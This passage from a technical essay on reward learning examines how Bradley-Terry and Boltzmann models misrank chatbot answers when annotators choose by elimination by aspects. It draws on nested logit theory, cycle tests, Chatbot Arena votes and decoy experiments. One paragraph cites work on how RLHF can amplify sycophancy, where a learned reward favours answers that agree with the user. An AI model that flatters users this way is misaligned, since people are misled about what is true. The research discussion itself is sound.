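Reward learners need parameters that carry over from one menu to another, and the tree and the nested logit model are not equivalent when their parameters are held fixed across menus. Suppose we fit a nested logit model to the annotator's three pairwise probabilities. A is outside the nest, so its comparisons with B and C follow the ordinary Boltzmann formula, and exp(V) must be proportional to the three answers' total weights, 12, 11 and 10. To match the 2 to 1 odds of B over C, λ must then be log 1.1 / log 2, or about 0.14. With no parameters left to adjust, the model predicts probabilities of 0.508 for A, 0.328 for B and 0.164 for C from the full menu, while the tree predicts 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167.

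When a nest has more than two answers, a nested logit model can fail to match a preference tree even on pairs. If a fourth answer also explained its steps and had a unique aspect of weight 4, no single λ for the nest would match the tree on every pair, because comparing the fourth answer with B would require a λ of about 0.24, while comparing B with C would still require 0.14.

Batley and Daly claim that their translation covers smaller menus, which they treat as cases where the missing option's weight is zero. But one of their nested logit parameters depends on the weights of all the options in the nest, so it changes whenever an option is removed. If the parameters must stay the same across menus, Tversky and Sattath were right that the models differ.

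The difference is tiny, however. Even a researcher who knew the pairwise probabilities exactly would need about 16,000 choices from the full menu to distinguish 0.508 from 0.500 by two standard errors. McFadden made a similar comparison in 1981, using choices between two options to predict choices among three. Batley and Daly quote his conclusion that for simple trees the models are "for all practical purposes indistinguishable".

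So the same data can support the view that the annotator eliminates answers, or the view that they give every answer a utility, add correlated shocks and choose the highest total. Even the first view has a utility-maximising version, since Kohli and Jedidi derived elimination by aspects from random utilities attached to the aspects. A tree that fits well is therefore weak evidence that the annotator eliminated answers.

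### Screening first, comparing afterwards

The models also differ when utilities depend on covariates, which are measured quantities such as price or travel time. In a nested logit model, V is usually a weighted sum of covariates and each λ is a constant. An equivalent tree would need every aspect weight, including those of shared aspects, to vary with the covariates. If only the unique aspects of a tree depend on covariates, an equivalent nested logit model needs a λ that varies with the covariates, so a faster train would change the correlation between the shocks to train and bus. Researchers wouldn't normally specify either model that way, so they fit the simple versions and compare them.

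Kohli and Jedidi use covariates to turn elimination into a two-stage model. Each option x gets a unique aspect with weight exp(r(x)), where r(x) is the sum of the option's measured qualities. The person still draws aspects in a random order. Shared aspects screen out the options that lack them, and the first unique aspect drawn determines the choice. A traveller might draw "ground" first, which rules out flying, and then choose between train, bus and car. If those three differ only in their unique aspects, the final choice follows the Boltzmann formula, so a short journey can make up for a long wait. The number of screens varies, and is zero if the traveller draws a unique aspect first.

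The screen can produce odd results when few options pass it. Suppose "ground" has weight 9, the flight's unique aspect has weight 1, and the only ground transport is a bad bus whose unique aspect has almost zero weight. The traveller takes the bus 90% of the time. As in ordinary elimination by aspects, the screen is not absolute. If the flight improves until its weight is 91, the bus's share falls to 9%.

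Kohli and Jedidi tested the model on the choices of 210 nonbusiness travellers between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, who could fly, drive, or take a train or bus. The tree put the three ground modes on one branch, where train and car shared a further aspect. Without covariates, the tree and the nested logit model had the same log-likelihood, −283.76. Kohli and Jedidi present this as confirmation of the equivalence, but any model that matches the four observed shares has that log-likelihood, including a plain multinomial logit with three constants.

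The comparison with covariates is more informative. Kohli and Jedidi included travel cost, time in the vehicle, waiting time, household income and party size. The tree and the nested logit model each had 11 parameters, and the log-likelihood was −150.74 for the tree and −169.11 for the nested logit. They also fitted the models to a random 90% of the choices and predicted the rest, repeating this 100 times. The tree predicted 81.6% of the held-out choices correctly, compared with 70.3% for the nested logit and 73.3% for the multinomial logit.

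The gap is large, but it comes from one small data set, and Kohli and Jedidi seem to have used the same travellers to choose the shape of the tree. The tree may also have done better because its formula lets covariates act differently, even if no traveller screened the options. In the fitted tree, about 44% of travellers first narrow their options to ground transport, and the rest choose from all four modes at once. In the nested logit model, everyone who ends up using ground transport first decides to travel by ground. Kohli and Jedidi say that only evidence about the decision process could show which model is right.

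The choice of model still matters for predictions. The tree predicts that making trains 10% faster would raise their share by 8.4 percentage points, while the nested logit model predicts a rise of 3.6 points.

### Options that cross two classifications

Hauser also describes cases that no tree can fit. Suppose a shop sells colour and black-and-white televisions, each as a portable or a console. A tree that divides first by colour puts the two portables on different branches, where they share no aspect, and a tree that divides first by portability does the same to the two colour sets. A Honda built in America causes the same problem in the car example, because it shares "Honda" with one branch and "American" with the other.

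In a tree, if x shares one aspect with y and another with z, then y and z must also share at least one of those two aspects. The televisions break this rule because the colour portable shares "colour" with the colour console and "portable" with the black-and-white portable, but the console and the black-and-white portable share neither aspect.

The difference affects predicted choices. Suppose all four aspects have equal weight and the shop stocks only those three televisions. Elimination by aspects predicts an even split between any two of them. From all three, it gives the colour portable a probability of 1/4 and the others 3/8 each, because the colour portable shares an aspect with each of the other two, which share none with each other. A tree that splits every pair evenly can't produce these probabilities. It can only make two options similar and the third distinct, so the distinct one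 gets at least 1/3 and the similar ones divide the rest equally.

Economists handle crossed groups with the cross-nested logit model, in which an option belongs partly to several nests. The colour portable might belong half to a "colour" nest and half to a "portable" nest. Kohli and Jedidi turn this model into a tree by splitting each option into partial copies, one per nest, and adding up the copies' probabilities. Batley and Daly reached the opposite conclusion, that the equivalence holds for trees but not for cross-nested models. They used a wider class of models from *A General and Operational Representation of Generalised Extreme Value Models* (Daly and Bierlaire, 2006) and found that some of its constants would have to vary with the aspect weights to match elimination by aspects.

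The two results concern different things. When a customer draws the aspect "colour", elimination by aspects keeps the portable colour television, but the tree of copies discards the copy of it in the "portable" nest. The tree can reproduce a cross-nested model's probabilities without describing how a customer eliminates actual televisions.

Oddly, the crossing becomes invisible when the shop stocks all four televisions. Write c, b, p and k for the weights of colour, black-and-white, portable and console. The recursion for the colour portable then simplifies to

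P = c / (c + b) × p / (p + k)

which is also the probability for someone who settles colour first and portability second, or the other way round. Hauser proved that, for arbitrary weights, elimination by aspects and a hierarchical rule agree only on trees and on complete grids like this one. On a grid, they agree only if the person ignores aspects found on both branches when choosing between them.

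Boltzmann rationality also fits the full grid perfectly, with log c + log p as the colour portable's reward, so the learner needs choices from a smaller menu to tell the two models apart. If colour and portable each have weight 3 and the other two aspects each have weight 1, elimination predicts that the colour portable beats the black-and-white console 75% of the time. The Boltzmann model fitted to the full grid predicts 90%.

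## What does a Boltzmann learner infer when people choose by elimination?

Suppose a developer shows the annotator the three chatbot answers two at a time, each pair equally often, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the choices. The annotator chooses by elimination, so A beats B 52% of the time and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 67% of the time. A beats each of the others more often than not and has the most total weight (12, against 11 for B and 10 for C). But even with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank B first, with 0.48 for B and 0.38 for A when C's score is set at 0.

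This happens because the training loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Adding up each answer's chances against its two rivals gives 12/23 + 12/22, or 1.07, for A, 11/23 + 2/3, or 1.14, for B, and 0.79 for C. B loses narrowly to A but beats C often enough to have the highest total. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as these totals, with B first.

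Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the general theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With unlimited data and a separately fitted score for each option, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their probability of beating a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. They study annotators who disagree with each other, but the proof uses only the pairwise probabilities, so it also covers one annotator whose choices vary.

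The scores also give poor predictions when the annotator sees all three answers.

| Choice | Elimination | Fitted Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B over C | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| A from all three | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| B from all three | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| C from all three | 0.17 | 0.24 |

A chatbot trained to maximise the fitted score would give answer B, although the annotator would pick A from the full set half the time. The two scores differ by only 0.11, but Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can turn a small gap into a large shift in what the chatbot produces.

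The error is larger when one option has everything another has and a little more. If Paris has a weight of 100, the cash bonus 1, and Rome 105 in Tversky's trip example, the traveller picks Rome over Paris with the bonus 51% of the time, but always picks Paris with the bonus over Paris without it. Bradley-Terry treats that easy decision between the two Paris trips as evidence of a large difference in value, so when fitted to all three pairs equally, it predicts that Paris with the bonus beats Rome 67% of the time.

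### The cycle test

If scores exist, the log odds of each choice are a difference between two scores. Adding these differences around a loop gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

For the annotator, the log odds are 0.087 for A over B, 0.693 for B over C and −0.182 for C over A. They add up to 0.598 instead of zero, so no scores can reproduce them.

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared options. If they do, we can build the scores by giving one option a score of 0 and adding up the log odds along a path to each of the others, because all paths to an option give the same score.

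Preferences can be transitive even when the sum is nonzero. This annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but the sizes of the first two preferences don't add up to the size of the third. The best Bradley-Terry fit spreads this error around the loop, and each of the three pairwise predictions in the table is off by 0.048.

Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing one would still leave a cycle, because any increasing curve implies strong transitivity, which the annotator's choices violate. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that comparisons can be split into score differences and cycles whatever the curve.

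When do the log odds pass the test? Write b and c for the weights that belong only to B and C, and s for the weight they share. Multiplying the odds around the loop gives

(b / c) × (s + c) / (s + b)

A's weight cancels out. In the example, b is 2, c is 1 and s is 9, so the product is 20/11 and its logarithm is 0.598. As s grows, the product approaches b / c, which is 2 in this case. If s is zero, the product is 1 and the choices pass the test. More generally, there is no error when no two options share an aspect, because elimination is then the same as Boltzmann rationality.

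The product is also 1 if b equals c, however much B and C have in common. In Debreu's record example, equal scores fit every pair but give the wrong probabilities when the shop stocks all three. Passing the cycle test on pairs therefore doesn't show that the scores will predict choices from larger menus.

### Which pairs the annotator sees

When no scores fit exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair comes up. Xing shows that, for choices close to even, the fit is a weighted least-squares approximation to the log odds, with each pair weighted by how often it was sampled. In the chatbot example, if the developer asks about A and B more than 2.8 times as often as about each of the other pairs, A moves back above B and becomes the inferred favourite, even though the annotator is the same person.

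If the developer leaves out one pair, the scores fit the other two perfectly because the comparisons no longer form a loop. If the developer never compares A with B, the scores imply that B would beat A 62.5% of the time. If the developer never compares B with C, the values of exp(r) are in the same 12:11:10 ratio as the total weights, because the remaining comparisons are between answers that share no aspects. Even these scores predict that the annotator will pick A from the full menu only 36% of the time, when the actual rate is 50%.

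Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests for cycles have no power when the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that no chain of comparisons leads back to its start. Their theorems cover measured margins, such as the points by which a team wins, but the same reasoning applies to choices, because some set of scores always fits when there is no loop. If an annotator sees only two answers to each prompt, the comparisons within a prompt never form a loop. Even with a loop, the developer in our example would need about 275 comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit at the 5% significance level.

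The choice of answers matters as well as the choice of pairs. With only A and B in the pool, A scores higher. Adding C, which resembles B and is slightly worse, puts B on top. Halpern and colleagues describe this kind of sensitivity as a particular problem for chatbots, because a language model asked for several answers often produces the same one in different words. They report a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. The designer has to choose how to measure that resemblance. The remedy may also be too weak when people choose by elimination. If A gets half the weight, and B and C get a quarter each, B still comes first.

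Using majority votes improves at least the order here. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the winner, and that Bradley-Terry then ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Under elimination, the option with more total weight always wins the majority, so this ranking matches the order of total weight, with A first. However, the developer needs about 1,400 votes between A and B to identify the majority correctly 95% of the time.

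### Uneven attention gives the same reversal

Xing arrives at the same reversal without elimination. In this model, each option has a deliberative reward, which is the value the person would give it after considering everything relevant. The log odds of a choice are

η + β × (difference in deliberative reward)

where β measures how much attention the person pays to this particular comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the better formatted one. Both can differ from pair to pair. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of gathering information. Xing uses the theory as motivation for the formula and doesn't derive the formula from it in general.

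When people's choices split almost evenly, the options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, as when the other is a fluent answer with a subtle error. The model distinguishes these cases, but Bradley-Terry treats both as a small difference in reward.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, Bradley-Terry works, because β only changes the scale. A default can also pass the cycle test but still mislead the learner. If people lean towards a familiar format by a fixed amount, the learner adds that amount to the reward of every answer in that format. Uneven attention usually fails the test. In Xing's example, three options have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log odds are ε for the first over the second, ε for the first over the third, and 5ε for the second over the third. The majority chooses correctly in every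 pair, but the fitted scores are about 2.7ε, 3.3ε and 0, which ranks the second option first. The second option still ranks first when ε is 0.4, where choices are no longer close to even.

Elimination produces this kind of data. If we treat total weight as the deliberative reward, the annotator's choices fit Xing's formula with β at 0.087 for A and B, 0.091 for A and C, and 0.693 for B and C. β is highest for B and C, which share an aspect, because the total-weight formula for pairs implies that β is about 2 divided by the weight of the unshared aspects when choices are near even. The higher β may therefore only mean that B and C have fewer differences to consider, not that the annotator paid closer attention to them.

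More comparisons won't separate the explanations. Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. A larger neural network or a Bayesian prior on rewards doesn't remove the ambiguity, because every such combination fits the data equally well. If we rule out defaults, the majorities fix the order, which for the annotator is A above B above C. But attention can still compensate for gaps of any size, so A could be 1 point better than B or 100.

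Low attention also makes each label less informative. For a given difference in reward, the information in one label is proportional to the square of β, so if attention halves, the learner needs about four times as many labels. Xing's lower bound applies to a learner that has to tell the annotator's actual log odds from the same log odds with the sign reversed. It implies that keeping the error rate at 5% takes more than 400 labels for A and B, the comparison that decides which answer is best, but only about 7 for B and C.

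### What real votes show

Xing tested whether real comparisons fail the cycle test, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The options here are the models, not their individual answers, so the scores resemble the ratings in a league table. From 57,477 comparisons of 64 models, Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31%, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group then had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

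Scores for 32 models have 31 independent differences, so the other 43 dimensions of the 74 log odds belong to cycles. Xing found that the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, with more weight on pairs that had more votes. Sampling noise would produce some cycles even if the score model were exactly right, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The average cyclic share in these simulations was 2.5%, and 5% of them had a share above 3.5%. The p-value was 0.008, and a likelihood-ratio test gave 0.007.

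The result depends somewhat on the choice of data. Requiring at least 50 votes per pair instead of 100 gives a p-value of 0.046, and requiring at least 200 gives 0.008. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06 on the original pairs, and the effect disappears when ties are counted this way with a lower vote threshold. Xing suggests that the ties dilute the signal.

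The misfit is also small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, on a scale where guessing a fair coin flip loses one bit. Xing's rough correction for noise reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits. But scores with a small loss can still rank options wrongly. In the chatbot example, the fit puts the wrong answer first and loses only about 0.007 bits per comparison. Xing's test rejects the scores as a description of the votes, but it doesn't show that they rank any two models wrongly.

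The test also doesn't show why the scores fail. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and Xing acknowledges that pooling them can create cycles by itself. Suppose three people rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all by 2 to 1. Elimination could also cause cycles, and we would expect them where some of the models resemble each other. The largest triangles in the data do involve closely related versions of models, but with so many triangles to search, none can be distinguished from chance, and Xing attaches no significance to them.

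Two other results support this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that language models' choices remain intransitive beyond sampling noise after controls for mixed prompts, the order of the options and their labels. This rules out several mundane explanations for language models, but not for people. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic component to an ordinary reward model and trains it on a large preference dataset. In one category of comparisons, accuracy rises from 55.9% with Bradley-Terry to about 57.6%. The gain is modest, and a model with cycles no longer gives each answer a single score to maximise.

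Xing also looked for signals that could separate attention from reward. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew which bar was closer and by how much. Sensitivity to the difference varied sixfold between participants, so pooling annotators could easily produce uneven β. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about that difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the easiest pairs. Judging angles isn't the same as having preferences, but annotation platforms often record response times already.

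### Simulations of the wrong human model

Researchers can check an inferred reward against the true reward in a simulation, but not with a real person, whose true reward they don't know. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control in small decision problems. They compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

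In simulations of biased behaviour, the Boltzmann learner sometimes did worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a bigger, more distant one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. The simulations didn't include elimination, but this result is encouraging for it because a designer would never know the aspect weights exactly.

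A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann formula and estimate β from data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimating β from people's behavior as they pursued a known reward. With simulated demonstrators, a fitted β improved on the default of 1 for short-sighted people and for those who cared mainly about the most intense moment, but not for optimists. The learner often still did much worse than one with the correct model. In a study of seven real users, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the interface made difficult, but made little difference with comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and the 2026 experiments with four levels of β showed the same pattern.

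Fitting β can't correct the ranking in the chatbot example, since it only changes the scale of the scores.

Since then, theory has begun to explain when a wrong model distorts the reward. Xing's results do this for rankings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study whether the learned reward favours answers that agree with the user when annotators favour them. If Bradley-Terry is correct, the average log odds between agreeing and disagreeing answers determine which kind the reward favours. If it isn't, the fitted reward can favour the opposite kind. They prove that this reversal can't happen when the average log odds are large enough relative to the model's average error. In the chatbot example, A's average lead over the other two answers is 0.13 in log odds, below the roughly 0.20 that their guarantee would require.

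## Do people choose by elimination, and how could one tell?

If people choose by elimination, a Boltzmann learner can rank their options wrongly. Psychologists and marketing researchers have plenty of evidence that people discard options for lacking some feature. They have less evidence for the details of Tversky's model, and some well-known experiments contradict them.

### Choices that look like elimination

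Tversky tested elimination by aspects against Luce's rule in 1972 with three tasks: judging the number of dots in a pattern, choosing between gambles, and picking the best college applicants. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, elimination predicted the choices of gambles and applicants better, while Luce's rule did better on the dots. The dot patterns differed in only one respect that mattered, but gambles and applicants differed in several, so two of them could be alike in some respects and not in others. The result counts against Boltzmann rationality for choices between options that differ in several respects. It is weaker evidence for elimination, because nested logit and correlated probit models also predict that an option draws disproportionately many choices away from options similar to it.

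In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) looked for elimination in each person's judgments separately. They asked people to rate 16 hypothetical notebook computers that differed in speed, memory, brand, price and hard drive, then checked whether a lexicographic rule could reproduce each person's ranking. Such a rule decides by the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. One person rated every fast computer above every slow one, giving 75 points to a fast, high-priced Dell with 32 MB of memory and 70 to a slower, low-priced Dell with 96 MB and the same hard drive.

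Only one person in five fitted the standard lexicographic rule, but the share rose to two-thirds when Kohli and Jedidi allowed two variations. People could be indifferent between some levels of an attribute, as the person above was between Dell and Compaq. They could also rank single features instead of whole attributes. For example, another person put Dells first, then went by price, and only then preferred Compaq to an unknown make. Someone following elimination by aspects behaves this way on a single occasion.

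These figures don't show that two-thirds of people refuse to make trade-offs, because a lexicographic rule over a finite list of levels is also a weighted sum with steep weights. Kohli and Jedidi prove that a weighted sum reproduces the rule if and only if the smallest step on each attribute is worth more than the largest possible change in all the less important attributes combined. If the faster processor is worth 10 points and everything else can add up to at most 9, a person who weighs everything will look lexicographic over these 16 computers. They might still give up the faster processor for ten times the memory, but no computer in the study offered that. The ratings also come from one occasion, so they can't show whether the order of features changes between occasions, as it does in Tversky's model.

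Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, modelled people as dropping the options that fail a test and then choosing among the rest by random utility, which allows for trade-offs. They fitted the model to a conjoint study of cameras (a survey in which people choose between invented products whose features vary systematically) and estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute. In 2006 they fitted elimination by aspects itself to another conjoint study, where it did worse than a model that screens first and compares afterwards.

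### Watching people decide

Choices don't reveal the steps that led to them, so psychologists have also recorded what people look at. In 1976 John Payne asked people to choose apartments using an information board, which hid each fact about each apartment until they asked for it. He could see which facts they looked up and in what order, and he had them think aloud. When there were two apartments, people searched as one would expect of someone weighing one against the other. When there were more, they tried to eliminate some quickly, after looking at only a few facts about them.

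Other experiments from that decade found a similar change within a single decision. People began by comparing many options on one attribute and rejecting some, then weighed the advantages of those that remained. Time pressure and missing information also pushed them towards shortcuts. These findings fit Gilbride and Allenby's result and suggest that Tversky's model describes the start of a choice among many options better than the end.

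### A decoy that hardly anyone chooses

Elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, so adding an option can't make an existing one more popular. It makes a sharper prediction for one kind of addition. Suppose a shop sells a target and a competitor, and adds a decoy that is worse than the target in some respect and better in none, but still beats the competitor in some way. The target has every aspect the decoy has, plus at least one more, so the target beats the decoy whatever order of aspects a customer uses. The customer therefore picks the target from all three exactly when they would have picked it over the competitor alone, and adding the decoy leaves both products' shares unchanged. Boltzmann rationality predicts instead that the decoy takes customers from both products in proportion to their shares.

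*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1981) reports the original experiment, in which neither prediction held. Its subjects, 153 business students, made choices in six categories (beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera films and television sets), with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated 40. Two weeks later, 102 of the students chose again with the decoys removed.

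The students picked a decoy only 2% of the time, but adding one changed their other choices. The cheaper beer's share was 43% without a decoy and 63% with the one just described. Each of the six products had two possible targets, and the target's share rose in 10 of these 12 cases, by 7 percentage points on average. This rise is called the attraction effect. The most effective decoys, like the beer rated 40, were worse than the target on the quality where the target was already weaker. They added 13 points to its share, while decoys that were worse only on the target's stronger quality added 4.

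The evidence is weaker when we compare each student's two answers. Among students who answered both times, the target's share rose only from 53% to 56%. Of the 117 switches to or from the target, 59% went towards it when the decoy was present, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Huber and colleagues suspect that some students simply repeated their earlier answers.

Later experiments found the effect outside shopping, and also found its limits. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) tested it in perceptual judgments by comparing how often people chose X when the decoy favoured X and when it favoured Y. The effect should make people choose X more often in the first case, whereas elimination by aspects predicts no difference. If nobody picks the decoys, such a difference also implies a violation of regularity, because at least one decoy must have made people choose the option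 it favours more often than they would without a decoy.

The attraction effect mostly disappears when options are shown as pictures instead of numbers. Brendl (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, writes that it has rarely appeared with visual options, and proposes that it needs qualities people can see as magnitudes, such as length or brightness, as opposed to shape or colour. Researchers also found no effect with drinks that people tasted or apartment views shown in photographs. Where the effect is absent, this objection to elimination by aspects no longer applies. In the experiments of *Perceptual Focus Effects in Choice*, however, adding dominated options made people less likely to choose the option that dominated them, and more likely to choose one that stood out visually. That also contradicts elimination by aspects, under which the decoys should have changed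 nothing.

A different kind of elimination could produce the attraction effect. Huber and colleagues suggest that people may hold a tournament, in which they compare two options, drop the loser and compare the winner with the next option. The decoy always loses to the target, but it sometimes eliminates the competitor first. Suppose the target and competitor are evenly matched, the decoy would beat the competitor 40% of the time, and the first pair is random. The target then wins 57% of the time instead of 50%, a rise about as large as the one in the experiment. Huber and colleagues offer two other explanations and don't try to decide between them, so the attraction effect counts against Tversky's formula but doesn't show that people never eliminate.

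### Compromises and gambles

Simonson and Tversky attribute the attraction effect to contrast, meaning that an option looks better when the set contains another that makes its trade-offs look favourable. They also propose that people avoid extremes, so an option gains when it becomes the middle one. The model Tversky had published twenty years earlier predicts that the option loses when this happens.

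Suppose someone is choosing among three cameras, one excellent and expensive, one middling in both quality and price, and one basic and cheap. The aspects are a strict and a lenient cutoff on each of quality and price. The excellent camera passes both quality cutoffs, the cheap one passes both price cutoffs, and the middle one passes the lenient cutoff on each. The middle camera therefore shares an aspect with each of the others, like the colour portable television, and with equal weights its probability is also only 1/4 when all three are on offer. Whatever positive weights the four cutoffs have, adding one extreme camera to a choice between the middle camera and the other extreme lowers the ratio of the middle camera's probability to the other extreme's.

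People also often violate strong transitivity when they choose between two options, as Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) find in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of several decades of experiments. It failed for about a quarter of the triplets in two experiments with gambles, and for nearly half in one about celebrities. Sampling noise would cause some of these failures, and choice by elimination allows the rest.

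One of their examples, however, also breaks moderate transitivity, which elimination requires. It uses three gambles, each worth about 87 cents on average:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People preferred gamble A to B with probability 0.59 and B to C with probability 0.72, but A to C with probability only 0.51. Moderate transitivity requires the last figure to exceed 0.59. Rieskamp and colleagues report the explanation that B and C offer such similar chances of winning that people concentrate on the prizes, where B looks much better. Elimination explains B's large lead over C in a similar way, because shared aspects drop out, but it can't explain why A does so badly against C. The example doesn't cleanly refute elimination, though, because the probabilities were converted from ratings of how strongly people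 preferred each gamble, and because a mixture of people who each choose by elimination can break moderate transitivity.

The same review describes an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who offered people gambles with the same odds and different prizes. As the prize increased, the acceptance rate rose along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping from zero to one at some minimum prize. A single cutoff can't produce that curve, so a learner that used elimination would need many cutoffs along the same scale, each with its own weight.

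### Annotators who read two long answers

None of these experiments studied people who rate AI answers. Huber's students compared beers described by two numbers each, while an annotator usually reads two long texts with no list of features. Payne's results suggest that people screen less when they have only two options. But reading takes time, and an annotator who finds a false statement in the first paragraph may reject the answer without finishing it. Screening may also be more common when annotators compare more than two answers. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time.

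The attraction effect may matter less for text. It requires a third option, the decoy, so it can't arise when an annotator compares only two answers. Most qualities of an answer, such as tone or clarity, also aren't given as numbers. But an annotator who sees several answers may well see a decoy, because a language model often produces two versions of the same answer, one worse than the other.

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of methods for training on preferences, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say that human preferences form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Elimination is one way that could happen, although by itself it never produces a cycle of majority choices. Disagreement between people could also be the cause, as with the Chatbot Arena votes.

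### When disagreement looks like elimination

Disagreement between annotators can produce exactly the same pooled choices as elimination by a single annotator whose order of aspects varies between occasions. This happens if each annotator always uses the same order, but the orders differ between annotators and each is as common among them as it would be across the single annotator's occasions.

In the chatbot example, the probabilities of 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C could describe one annotator whose mood varies, or a team in which half the members always pick A, a third always pick B and a sixth always pick C. The team's members don't have to eliminate anything. They may weigh every quality carefully and reach different conclusions.

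Even people who follow the Boltzmann formula can look like eliminators when their choices are pooled. Suppose half of a record shop's customers strongly prefer Debussy, the other half strongly prefer Beethoven, and nobody cares about conductors. When the shop adds a second Beethoven recording, the Debussy keeps its half of the sales and the two Beethoven recordings split the other half. The pooled choices violate IIA even though each customer satisfies it. So when pooled data show that similar options compete more closely, the learner can't conclude that any individual chooses by elimination.

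Pairwise data make this worse. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences aren't enough to identify the hidden types of annotator, which requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, suppose half the annotators in one team rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second team all six rankings are equally common. Both teams split evenly on every pair, but when they choose from all three answers, the first team never picks B and the second picks it a third of the time. In this example the developer could also tell the teams apart by linking each annotator's pairwise choices, because everyone in the first team who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, compared with only a third of those in the second.

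### What further data would show

Boltzmann rationality is a special case of choice by elimination. Kohli and Jedidi note that the rank-ordered logit model, which extends Boltzmann rationality to rankings, is also a special case. With enough aspects, elimination will therefore always fit the training data at least as well as either model, so a better fit to existing choices isn't enough to favour it. Researchers need to compare the models' predictions on new data, preferably where those predictions differ greatly.

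Three models can make the same predictions for the full menu in the chatbot example and different predictions for almost everything else. In the table below, the first model is a single annotator whose order of aspects changes with each choice. The second is a team whose members have different but fixed orders. The third is an annotator who follows the Boltzmann formula, with exp(r) in the ratio 3:2:1.

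| Observation | Changing order | Permanent orders | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen from all three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A chosen over B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| C ranked second when B is first | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Same answer when A and B come up again | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Asking annotators for a second choice takes little extra effort and helps distinguish elimination from Boltzmann rationality. Under elimination, someone who picks B has probably done so because it explains its steps, and C comes second 86% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, the runner-up is usually A, which has the higher reward, and C comes second only 25% of the time. A few dozen rankings would be enough to tell these rates apart. The 86% figure depends on the annotator keeping one order of aspects in mind for the whole ranking. If they draw new aspects before naming a runner-up, the rate falls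 to 45%, so rankings can also help show whether annotators do this, which single choices can't. But rankings can't rule out every alternative to elimination. Any random utility model that matches the choices from each pair and from all three answers must also give 86%, provided the utilities stay fixed during the ranking.

A developer could test elimination more directly by offering a decoy, a copy of B without its diagram, alongside A and B. Under elimination, B's share would stay at 48%. Under Boltzmann rationality it would fall, and an attraction effect would raise it. To detect a rise of 7 percentage points with 80% probability, the developer would need about 800 choices with the decoy and 800 without it.

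The developer has to ask the same person again to separate changing moods from permanent disagreement. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people reverse about 25% of their choices when they see the same pair of gambles twice, if the two gambles have roughly equal expected winnings. Someone who picks their favourite 85% of the time would reverse that often. In a study by Hey, 53 people made the same 100 choices in each of five sessions. They reversed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two, and only one person made identical choices in the last three sessions. Both kinds of variation are therefore real, and a likelihood for many annotators should allow for both. Annotators may remember their earlier answers, so the repeats need to be well spaced.

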